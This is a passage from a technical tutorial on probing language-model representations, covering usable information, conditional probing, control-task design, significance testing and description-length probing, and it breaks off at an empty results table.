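Llama has a reversal in the other direction. Between 25% and 75% depth, inflection accuracy rises by 0.5 points and selectivity falls by 4.2, while lexeme accuracy rises by 2.2. In both models, selectivity moves in the opposite direction to lexeme accuracy, so ranking these layers by selectivity would largely mean ranking them by how poorly a probe can identify the word.

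### Usable information

A more direct comparison measures how much a layer helps a probe predict the tag beyond what the word already provides. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantity that depends on what the probe can compute. Mutual information can't distinguish lossless layers because it is the same for all of them.

Their definition starts from a predictive family *V*, a set of functions that turn a representation into probabilities for the labels. All linear probes of a given size form one such family. For a tag Z and a representation R, the *V*-entropy is

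H_V(Z|R) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[R](Z)]

where *f*[R](Z) is the probability that probe *f* gives to the correct tag and "inf" means the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. This is the expected cross-entropy of the best probe in the family. H_V(Z) is the same quantity for probes that receive no representation. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call *V*-information, is the reduction:

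I_V(R→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|R)

If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that probes in the family be able to ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights to zero. The arrow shows the direction of prediction, which matters because predicting Z from R may be much easier than predicting R from Z.

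A representation can contain information about a tag that a linear probe cannot use. In an invented example, a representation consists of two independent numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the tag is "noun" if they differ and "verb" if they match. The numbers determine the tag, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The best a linear probe can do is assign each tag a probability of 50% every time, so the information usable by linear probes is 0 bits. If the next layer computes a third number that is 1 when the first two differ and 0 otherwise, the information usable by linear probes rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information remains 1 bit.

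Computation can therefore create usable information, though it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted text, which contains the same information as the original but is useless to a reader until someone decrypts it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training language models. A math problem with a single answer already determines that answer, so training cannot add mutual information about the answer but can make it easier to extract.

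Usable information also has to be estimated from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the probe family's ability to fit random noise, so more expressive families need more data to guarantee the same precision. Halving the bound typically takes about four times as much data, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

### Conditional probing

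One way to allow for word identity is to probe a baseline B, such as the network's input vectors, and subtract its score from the layer's score. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) calls this baselined probing. It cannot change the ranking of layers, because it subtracts the same number from each layer's score. It also penalises a layer for lacking information that the word itself supplies.

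Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes:

1. Train one probe on the baseline joined to the layer's vector, [B; R].
2. Train another of the same design on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, [B; 0].
3. Subtract the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's.

The result estimates the conditional usable information

I_V(R→Z|B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B, R)

Suppose that half the tokens in a text are words with a fixed tag, split evenly between nouns and verbs, and the other half are words like *run*, which are nouns half the time and verbs the other half. The tag's entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the word leaves 0.5 bits, because it determines the tag for only half the tokens. Suppose also that a layer encodes the tag of every ambiguous word but contains no information about the tags of the others. That layer alone also leaves 0.5 bits, so baselined probing gives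 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as if the layer added nothing. But the word and the layer together leave no uncertainty, so conditional probing gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on ELMo with linear probes, using the input layer as the baseline. They tested five properties: coarse part-of-speech tags (17 classes), fine-grained English part-of-speech tags, the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, named entities, and the sentiment of a sentence. The table gives their results in bits.

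| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine-grained tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1's lead on fine-grained tags shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01. Most of that lead therefore came from information that the probe could also get from the input layer, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about word identity. But with linear probes, layer 2 still provides no more part-of-speech information beyond the word than layer 1, and possibly slightly less, even though its selectivity is higher.

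The effect is larger in RoBERTa, a transformer with the same general design as BERT and 12 layers above its input vectors. Subtracting the published entropies from those of the baseline gives these gains in bits:

| Layer | Coarse tags, baselined | Coarse tags, conditional | Dependency labels, baselined | Dependency labels, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
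| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

Conditioning reverses the ranking of layers 1 and 12 on coarse tags. Layer 1 scores 0.016 bits higher than layer 12 in baselined probing but 0.025 bits lower in conditional probing. Their accuracies are nearly the same, at 96.8% and 96.9%. From layer 4 to layer 12, the baselined score drops by 0.044 bits and the conditional score by only 0.007. The late layers make information from the word itself harder to extract but keep nearly all the information that context adds.

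By contrast, the conditional score for dependency labels still falls by 0.089 bits between layers 4 and 12, compared with 0.119 bits before conditioning, so most of that decline is a loss of information that the input layer could not supply. Conditioning changed the pattern across layers very little for named entities and sentiment. Word identity is therefore a good explanation for the apparent decay of part-of-speech information in RoBERTa, but not for the decay of the other properties.

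### Choosing the baseline

The baseline should include the information that the experimenter wants to rule out as an explanation for the score, in a form that the probe can use. Input vectors are a natural choice for word identity, but a linear probe may not extract all the information they contain about a word. If a later layer rearranges that information so that a linear probe can extract more of it, conditional probing counts the extra information as new. The layer has made more information usable, but this doesn't show that it used the context. Adding a separate indicator for each word type to the baseline would let a linear probe learn every training word's usual tag, though it would not help with new words.

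Shortcuts other than word identity need different baselines. For example, an untrained LSTM retains traces of neighbouring words, so a claim about grammar might need a baseline that includes the neighbours' input vectors. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends choosing the baseline before looking at any probe scores. If there is no single right choice, it recommends reporting a series of baselines, each adding something to the previous one.

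Garg used a text-only baseline to test a published claim that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. Counts of short letter sequences in place names explained 61% of the variance in coordinates worldwide, and the published probes explained much more. For places in New York City, the letter counts explained 33%, with a confidence interval of 29% to 37%, while the published probes explained 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger. The New York probes therefore give no evidence that either model represents the city's layout beyond what can be predicted from the names.

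Requiring a fixed margin over the baseline is cruder. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes for moral content to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. That margin would be nearly impossible to reach in part-of-speech tagging, where predicting the tag from the word alone is already about 90% accurate.

Comparisons across datasets are also difficult because the data may limit how much any representation can add. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on data in which the individual studies were noisier. The gain from conditional probing, measured as a share of variance explained, fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest gain that the inputs allowed also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model recovered about 95% of the possible gain both times, so the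 drop is not evidence of a worse representation. Dividing by the largest possible gain matters when comparing two models, or one model at two times, on different data. It cannot change the ranking of two layers of one network on the same data, because the largest possible gain is the same for both.

### Matching the size of the probes

Padding the baseline with zeros gives both probes the same number of inputs and weights. This only partly equalizes them, because weights attached to zeros don't affect the predictions. Hewitt and colleagues note that any constant would work in place of the zeros, as would a probe on the baseline alone. The probe that receives the layer's vector can still overfit in ways that the baseline probe cannot.

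Their results contain small signs of such errors. In theory, adding the baseline to a layer can't raise the entropy, because the probe could ignore the extra inputs. Yet the entropy for named entities rose from 0.168 to 0.171 bits at layer 8 of RoBERTa, and for sentiment from 0.545 to 0.549 bits at layer 4. A stricter comparison would replace the zeros with layer vectors from other, randomly chosen tokens. The second probe would then have as many active inputs as the first, but could learn almost nothing from the replacement vectors.

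Layers of one transformer usually have the same width, but different models often don't. A linear probe for 45 tags has 34,560 weights on 768-dimensional vectors and 184,320 on 4,096-dimensional ones. A higher score for the wider model may therefore come from the larger probe or from the larger vectors. Reducing both models' vectors to the same number of dimensions makes the probes the same size, but it may discard more relevant information from one model than from the other.

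### When a small difference between layers is real

Two kinds of chance can produce a small gap: the choice of test examples and the randomness in training the probes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test for the first. If *b* tokens are right only with the first probe and *c* only with the second, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

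and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes made roughly 1,120 errors on layer 1 and 1,360 on layer 2, out of 40,117 tokens. Even if the two probes never erred on the same token, the statistic would be about 23, and shared errors would make it larger. The gap of 0.6 points is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the test set, although the test treats tokens as independent, which words in the same sentence are not.

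McNemar's test compares two trained probes, so it cannot show how the result might change if they were retrained. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their probes with five random seeds and looked for a statistical power of at least 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They suggest that a gap of around 0.5 points in a pilot study may mean there is no difference. To check, they recommend repeating the comparison on several subsamples, or dividing the data into a number of parts, such as six, and rotating which ones are used for validation and testing.

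Their formula for the amount of training data needs more caution because it miscounts the possible probes. A probe has *D* + 1 weights of 32 bits each, so there are 2 to the power of 32(*D* + 1) possible probes, but the formula uses 2³² × (*D* + 1). In their example of 65,536 training examples and vectors of 4,096 numbers, correcting this raises the guaranteed margin of error from 3.9 percentage points to over 100, which guarantees nothing. The recommended amounts did reach the desired power in their experiments, so they may still be useful as a rule of thumb.

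The number of seeds needed depends on how much scores vary between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation *s*, the difference between two averages of *n* runs each has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*). For a gap *d* to be at least three standard errors wide, *n* must be at least 18*s*²/*d*². Five seeds per layer are therefore enough when *s* is half of *d*, but 18 are needed when *s* equals *d*.

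Hewitt and colleagues report one value per probe, without error bars, but one of their comparisons is close to a repeat run. They trained a second linear probe on RoBERTa's input vectors, with twice as many inputs but no new information. Its entropy differed from the first probe's by 0.001 bits for coarse tags and 0.004 bits for sentiment. Judged against these differences, the 0.044-bit decline in the baselined tag score is reliable, but the 0.007-bit decline that remains after conditioning needs more runs to confirm.

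Selectivity also depends on which random control labels are drawn, because the label for a common word such as *the* affects thousands of tokens. Each seed should therefore use a new draw of the control labels, and both layers should share that draw so that the choice of labels affects them alike.

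## Choosing a control for probes of large language models

In part-of-speech tagging, a control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. This works because words recur and a probe can usually tell from a vector which word it came from. Researchers who probe large language models often want to predict a property of a whole text instead, such as whether a statement is true. Most texts occur only once in a dataset, so the control task has to base its random labels on something else. Some researchers shuffle the labels, but this control cannot detect memorising.

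### What the random labels must follow

A control shows how much a probe can memorise only if its labels follow a feature that meets three conditions:

- The vectors contain the feature in a form that the probe can use. No probe could learn a random label for each line number in the data file, because the vectors contain no trace of line numbers.
- The same values of the feature occur in the training and test data, with the same labels. Otherwise, whatever the probe memorised in training is useless in the test.
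- The labels are unrelated to the concept. A control that gave each word its most common part of speech would largely repeat the real task.

The feature should also be a plausible shortcut. A probe may be able to memorise a label for every word, but such memorisation can explain a high score on the real task only if words predict the real labels.

### Shuffling labels one example at a time

Suppose a researcher shuffles the labels among all the examples, trains a probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The probe's predictions are then independent of the test labels. If label *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the test labels and the probe predicts it for a share *q*ₖ of the examples, the expected accuracy is

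Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

With *K* equally common labels, every *p*ₖ is 1/*K* and the *q*ₖ add up to 1, so the expected accuracy is 1/*K* whatever the probe predicts, even if it memorised every training label. Selectivity is then accuracy minus a constant, so it ranks probes in the same order as accuracy.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind in *Knowing Before Answering*. They gave language models a question and five retrieved documents, which contained one answer, no answer or two conflicting answers. A linear probe on a single layer predicted which of the three cases applied, with accuracy between 0.69 and 0.91 across 16 models. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy was between 0.326 and 0.341 for the 13 models in their table. Subtracting these scores from the original accuracies breaks two ties between models but doesn't reverse any rankings.

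Huq and colleagues conclude from the gap that the probe's performance depends on meaningful labels. But any probe that beats chance on new examples would show such a gap, even if it relied on a shortcut. They also tried an MLP probe, which raised validation accuracy from 0.73 to 0.83 for the small model OLMo-2-1B but by only 0.01 for two larger models. They suggest that a linear probe has more trouble reading the signal in small models. The MLP may instead have learned to recognise particular documents, since the same document can appear for several questions. Shuffling the labels can't distinguish these explanations because both probes would then score about 0.33. A control could at least measure how well each probe memorises documents by giving each document a random label and each example the label of its first document.

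When labels are uneven, shuffling them can even give higher selectivity to a probe that memorises. If 90% of the labels are "no", a probe that hasn't memorised the shuffled labels may always answer "no" and score 90%. A probe that has memorised them may answer "no" to a random 90% of new examples, so its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If both probes are equally accurate on the real task, the selectivity of the one that memorises is 8 points higher.

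Shuffled labels can still reveal errors in the experiment. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a study of how to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, includes them for this purpose. If a probe beats chance on random labels, information has leaked from the test data into the probe's training, usually through the way the researcher scaled the vectors or split the data.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. It omits the requirement that every occurrence of a word, or of another feature, gets the same label. A reader who followed this description literally could shuffle labels example by example, and every accurate probe would then look selective. The survey takes high selectivity to mean that the representation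 encodes the property, which would be the wrong conclusion in that case. It recommends reporting a control-task baseline, but that baseline is hard to interpret unless researchers also report how they assigned the random labels.

### When a feature does not recur or does not help

Assigning labels by feature also fails if the feature's values don't recur, as happened on the word-sequence tasks in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. One task was to predict how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would suggest. The researchers put 80% of the word pairs in the training set and the rest in the test set, so no pair occurred in both. The control probe therefore could not generalise, but a probe on the real task could, because every word in the test pairs had also occurred in training.

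The score on these tasks was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. If a probe's predictions have the right average but are unrelated to the targets, then

R² = −(variance of the predictions) / (variance of the targets)

The more strongly a probe fits the random training values, the more its predictions tend to vary, and the further its control score falls below zero. Overfitting in the control can therefore raise selectivity and make the probe look better. For word pairs, the best real score in Pythia-1B was 0.625. If the control predictions had half the variance of the targets, the control score would be −0.5 and selectivity would be 1.125, which is higher than a perfect real score.

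This split needs no control for memorised pairs, because they cannot help on the real task. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, use such a split deliberately. They probed models for judgements such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally, using stories generated from templates. They trained the probes on seven types of scenario and tested them on an eighth, so memorised plots could not help. For each feature, a researcher can either hold out some of its values or let them recur and measure memorising with a control, but the control is meaningless if the values are held out.

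Even a control that a probe can learn may not be very informative. For example, selectivity was negative on the Pythia study's two dependency tasks, but this may mean little because the real labels depended mostly on context. A baseline that gives each word its most common real label would show how much a probe could have gained by memorising words.

For many of the other tasks, control scores barely changed while the models trained, so selectivity rose and fell almost exactly with the real score. The researchers compared when each probe's score rose fastest with when the training loss first became especially sensitive to the concept's directions. Using the real score instead of selectivity changed the result in only 2 of 24 comparisons. The nearly constant control scores on these tasks are informative, unlike those from shuffled labels. They show that easier word recognition did not cause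 the real scores to rise.

The same study included a task with a strong shortcut. A probe read the vector of the last word before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. Every sentence had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The control gave each possible last word a random label. A last-word baseline, which guessed each word's most common real label, was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a majority baseline, which always guessed the more common label overall. The last word probably predicts so well because it is often one of the nouns of the opposite number, so *cabinet* suggests a plural verb. The probe reached about 93%, which is 26 points above the majority baseline but only 8 above the last-word baseline.

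### Position in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, saved the model's vector at every token of these chains. They inserted each vector into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, and trained linear probes to predict the label on new questions.

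Vectors from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by estimating a vector's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this:

- The origin control gives every position in the chain a fixed random label. It tests how well the probe can learn an arbitrary rule about positions.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among all the vectors at the same position. It preserves each position's success rate but makes it random which questions succeed.

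Their score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering vector above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. Suppose that vectors in the first half of the chain succeed 30% of the time and those in the second half 10%. A probe that can tell only which half a vector came from would score 1 on an origin control that labelled the halves differently, but only 0.66 on the within-position control. The first score reflects how well the probe reads position, and the second how much that ability could help on the real task.

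The table gives results for three tasks on layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. The control scores were calculated from the published selectivities. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems.

| Task | Real AUROC | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.747 | 0.132 | 0.699 | 0.180 |
| GSM8K | 0.773 | 0.554 | 0.219 | 0.574 | 0.199 |
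| Boolean expressions | 0.709 | 0.609 | 0.100 | 0.508 | 0.201 |
| Average of 25 tasks | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |

Multistep arithmetic has a higher AUROC than GSM8K but lower selectivity with both the origin and within-position controls. Its AUROC ties for sixth among the 25 tasks, but its within-position selectivity is the lowest, so much of its high AUROC may come from position. The reversal is clearer with the origin control, where the selectivity gap between the two tasks is 0.087. With the within-position control, the gap is only 0.019, not much more than the standard deviation of AUROC across test folds (0.007 for GSM8K and 0.012 for multistep arithmetic).

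The reversal also depends on subtracting the scores. The maximum selectivity is 0.301 for a probe with a within-position control score of 0.699, and 0.426 for one with a control score of 0.574. As a share of the possible improvement, multistep arithmetic is ahead again, with 60% to GSM8K's 47%, and it also leads slightly with the origin control. A more direct test would compute AUROC using only pairs of vectors from the same position, which would remove the effect of position without subtraction.

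If a probe has high selectivity on the within-position control, the success rates of positions can't fully explain its score. The probe might still rely on shortcuts that vary among vectors at the same position, such as recognising easy questions or tokens that state the final answer. To test for the token shortcut, a researcher could assign random labels by token instead of by position.

The origin control also stops working when the probe moves to a new task. The same positions occur in the new task, but Mehrafarin and Konstas drew the random labels separately for each task, so a rule learned on one task doesn't help on another. They therefore used only the within-position control for transfer between tasks. Probes for this control averaged an AUROC of 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position explains very little of the transfer.

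### Surface differences between two sets of texts

To find out whether a model has seen certain texts in training, a researcher can train a probe to separate them from texts that the model has not seen. But the two sets may also differ in topic or style. A control with random labels does not test whether the probe relies on those differences, because shuffling the labels removes them along with any effect of training.

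Braun keeps the real labels but replaces the model's vectors with surface features, including short letter sequences, text length, punctuation, the average of the word embeddings, and the probability another language model assigns to the text. A separate classifier uses these features to try to tell the sets of texts apart. On WikiMIA, a popular dataset that separates Wikipedia texts by date, this classifier was about 86% accurate. On texts from the training and validation portions of the Pile, a large text collection, it scored between 49% and 52%, which is about chance. A probe that does well on WikiMIA may therefore be detecting dates and topics, so Braun's method doesn't support a conclusion from that dataset, however well the probe does.

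If the probe clearly beats the surface classifier, that classifier's features are unlikely to explain the probe's full score. This is convincing only if the classifier is strong. Braun simulated data in which the model had memorised nothing, then tested whether the probe's largest lead over the classifier at any layer was significant. The test wrongly found memorisation in 3% of cases when the classifier had 96 features and in 99% when it had 1,200. The larger classifier had more weights to estimate from the same amount of data, so its accuracy was 57%, compared with 65% for the smaller one. This widened the probe's lead for a reason unrelated to the model.

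The classifier also needs features that can detect the surface cues a probe might use. Huq and colleagues found that one based on weighted word counts identified the three document cases with only 35.6% accuracy. This doesn't rule out surface cues, because they created each conflicting document by copying the correct one and replacing the answer. These sets of five therefore contained two nearly identical documents, which word counts over the whole text would hardly reveal. A measure of the overlap between documents might detect most of the conflicts. Until someone tests this, repeated text could explain the probe's success on conflicts.

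### A control for a probe of truth

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the truth of statements such as "Lyon is in France". The dataset has 20 countries with 20 cities each, and every city appears in one true statement and one false one. The researcher arranges the false statements so that each country appears in 20 of them, matching its 20 true statements. The probe reads the vector at the country's name, and both statements about a city go in the same set, either training or test.

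The control can assign labels by country but not by city, because no city occurs in both the training and test sets. The researcher labels ten random countries "true" and the other ten "false", and gives each statement its country's label. The vector at the country's name should encode which country it is, all 20 countries recur in the test set, and the control label matches the real one for exactly half the statements. Repeating this a few times with new random labels is worthwhile, because a draw that labels most European countries "true" might be unusually easy to learn.

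The results might look like this, in per cent:

| Probe | Real accuracy | Country control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92 | 70 | 22 |
| MLP | 95 | 96 | −1 |

The ranking reverses, but memorising countries can't explain the MLP's 95% accuracy, because half the statements about each country are true. The control shows only that the MLP can learn arbitrary rules about countries. The result would be more worrying if 80% of the statements were true for half the countries and 20% for the other half, because memorising each country's usual label would then give 80% accuracy on the real task.

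The researcher still needs a surface classifier, because the spelling of a city's name may hint at its country. Garg's letter counts predicted much of where places are. The classifier has to consider the city and country names together, because adding up separate evidence from each would score about 50% on this balanced dataset, even if the city's spelling revealed its country. It could instead predict the country from the city's spelling and check whether it matches the one in the statement. If this classifier scored 75%, the linear probe's lead would be 17 points instead of 42.

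It is harder to decide whether to control for the probability that another language model assigns to the statement. True statements may be more common in text, so a probe could be detecting familiar wording. But the other model may also assign a high probability to a statement because it has learned the same fact, in which case subtracting its score would hide a real representation of truth. The researcher can report the comparison with and without this feature, then test the probe on familiar falsehoods such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If the probe often labels these true but classifies less familiar statements of the same form correctly, it is probably responding to how common a claim is.

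## Measuring description length

A control task needs a recurring feature for its random labels to follow, and it produces a second accuracy to weigh against the first. Description length is a single score that reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Suppose two probes reach the same accuracy, but one needs a thousand training examples and the other a million, or one needs 40 hidden units and the other 400. The probe that needs fewer examples or units gives a shorter description of the labels.

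### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Voita and Titov took their set-up from *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), which measured how well image classifiers compress the labels of their training data. In the version for probes, Alice has the vectors and labels of *n* word tokens, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and Bob has to recover them all exactly. Nobody builds the transmission system, because only the number of bits matters.

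Without a probe, Alice can treat all *K* possible labels as equally likely and spend log₂ *K* bits on each. This is the uniform code, and its length is

*n* log₂ *K*

The Penn Treebank training set has 950,028 tokens and 45 tags, so the uniform code takes 5.49 bits per token, or about 5.2 million bits in total.

Alice can save bits by giving likely tags short codewords. Suppose that a token has four possible tags, with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob can tell where each one ends. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and

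2⁻¹ + 2⁻² + 2⁻³ + 2⁻³ = 1

This sum cannot exceed 1 for any code of this kind, so Alice can't shorten one of these codewords without lengthening another. This limit is called Kraft's inequality, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also starts from it. The terms of the sum behave like probabilities. Conversely, any set of probabilities *q* gives a code in which tag *z* takes −log₂ *q*(*z*) bits, so a tag with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a tag with probability 1/8 takes 3.

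Averaged over the tokens, this cost is the cross-entropy. A probe supplies a new *q* for each token from its vector *h*, so the labels cost

−Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*z*ᵢ|*h*ᵢ)

bits in total, where *p*(*z*ᵢ|*h*ᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Individual costs are rarely whole numbers, but Alice can encode the sequence as a whole and lose at most one bit to rounding. Researchers already minimise this sum when they train a probe. Most software reports it with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

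### Why the probe has a price

So far Bob has had the same probe as Alice. But he cannot train it himself, because he has no labels. Alice has to get it to him somehow, and the total must include the bits this takes. If those bits were not counted, Alice could train an enormous probe to memorise every label and predict it with probability 1, and sending the labels would take 0 bits.

The obvious method is to send the weights first and then the labels, which is called a two-part code. At the usual 32 bits per weight, this code is too long to be useful. Voita and Titov's main probe, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, has about 2.07 million weights when its input is a 1,024-dimensional ELMo vector. Sending them would take 66 million bits, nearly 13 times as many as the uniform code needs for the labels. Blier and Ollivier give a similar example for CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 labelled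 pictures, where sending a network with a million weights takes about 200 times as many bits as the uniform code.

When the description length includes the bits needed to encode the probe, memorising random labels no longer shortens it. Blier and Ollivier prove this by counting. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than *m* bits, so short programs can produce only a tiny share of all possible label sequences. For labels drawn independently and uniformly, the chance that any method saves more than 21 bits over the uniform code is less than one in a million. Blier and Ollivier also trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random labels. Ordinary training could fit those labels, but when the training objective included the bits needed to encode the weights, the total description length settled at that of the uniform code and the weights held no information.

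Control tasks that assign tags by word type are different, because Alice needs to convey each type's tag only once. She can therefore encode the labels with a code much shorter than the uniform one, though it still has to specify an arbitrary tag for each type.

### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, its random seed, the training procedure and a rule for when to stop. They also divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the labels of the first block with the uniform code. Both of them now have the same labelled examples, so both can train the same probe, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The length is

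*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ *p*ₛ₋₁(*z*ᵢ|*h*ᵢ)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *s* runs over the later blocks, *i* runs over the tokens in block *s*, and *p*ₛ₋₁ is the probe trained on all the blocks before *s*.

This favors representations that let the probe learn from few labels, as a small example shows. It has 16 binary labels, split into blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. The probe learns the pattern quickly with representation A, whereas with representation B it learns almost nothing until it has trained on eight labels. The table gives the probability of the correct label, held constant within each block for simplicity, and the resulting code length.

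| Block | Labels | A: probability | A: bits | B: probability | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | uniform | 2.00 | uniform | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Total | 16 | | 3.99 | | 7.30 |

On the last block, both probes are right every time and equally confident, so neither accuracy nor cross-entropy distinguishes them there. The code for B is still nearly twice as long because its probe was wrong or unsure more often on earlier blocks.

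The online code implicitly includes a description of the probe, even though Alice never sends any weights. Suppose both probes, once trained on all 16 labels, give every correct label a probability of 0.97. Someone who already had either trained probe could then encode the labels in 0.70 bits. Subtracting this from the totals leaves 3.29 bits for A and 6.60 for B. Voita and Titov interpret this remainder as the number of bits used to describe the probe.

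For years this interpretation was only an intuition, since every bit that Alice sends encodes a label. Yang and colleagues have now proved a version of it: if a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of its trained weights. Labels that the network merely memorised also add to the difference. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a related quantity that, as Yang and colleagues describe it, subtracts the loss on test data instead. On pure noise this second difference is about zero, because the network predicts new labels no better at the end of training than at the beginning.

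The online code works less well with large probes, which may overfit the first small blocks and make confident mistakes. Encoding a label that the probe gave a probability of 0.001 takes about 10 bits. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted CIFAR10 labels better than the uniform code after 1,000 images, but its total code remained longer than the uniform code's until 5,000. They reduced the problem by letting the code switch between models as the amount of data grew.

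### The variational code

The variational code does include the weights explicitly, but with only as much precision as each one needs. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the possible weights. Alice then learns a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for weights that hardly matter. The length is

KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*z*ᵢ|*h*ᵢ)]

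where the expectation is over probes with weights drawn from β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(β‖α) is the cost of the probe, and the rest is the cost of the labels.

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If β has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to describe. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. A weight whose β is the same as the prior takes no bits, so Alice can just draw it at random.

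Alice still sends exact weights, but by the bits-back argument, not all of their bits count toward the description length. She picks the weights at random from β and can use the random choice to carry part of some other message. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can work out β himself and recover that part of the message, so its bits are subtracted from the total.

Training a probe for this code means minimising the whole expression. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing entire units from the network, so training also produced a pruned probe whose size they could inspect.

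### Compression and the choice of code

Codelengths grow with the number of labels, so researchers usually compare them with the uniform code. Voita and Titov define compression as

uniform codelength / codelength

A compression of 1 means no saving, and higher is better. In the example above, compression is 4.0 for A and 2.2 for B. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) used the online code to test whether a forecasting model represents the frequency of a wave. They report "space saving" rather than compression. Space saving is 1 minus the inverse of compression, so it is 75% for A and 54% for B.

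The uniform code is a weak baseline when labels are uneven. If 90% of the labels are "no", a code that ignores the vectors and uses only the label frequencies takes 0.469 bits per label, a compression of 2.1. A compression above 1 is therefore evidence about the vectors only if the labels are roughly balanced or the compression is also higher than the frequency code's.

Both codes give upper bounds on the shortest possible description, in spite of the word "minimum" in the method's usual name, minimum description length probing. Voita and Titov consider the choice between them mostly a matter of convenience:

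- The online code works with any ordinary probe. Their blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, which takes ten rounds of training. That is less work than it sounds, because the ten training sets together contain about as many examples as the full dataset. The first block costs 0.1% of the uniform code, so compression can never exceed 1,000.
- The variational code requires a special probe and longer training, 200 passes through the data in their experiments. It is worth the trouble when the size of the probe is itself of interest.

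The online code is the safer default for comparing layers or networks, because the variational code also depends on the prior and on how well the optimisation works.

### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested the method with their main probe on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then for the control.

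| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
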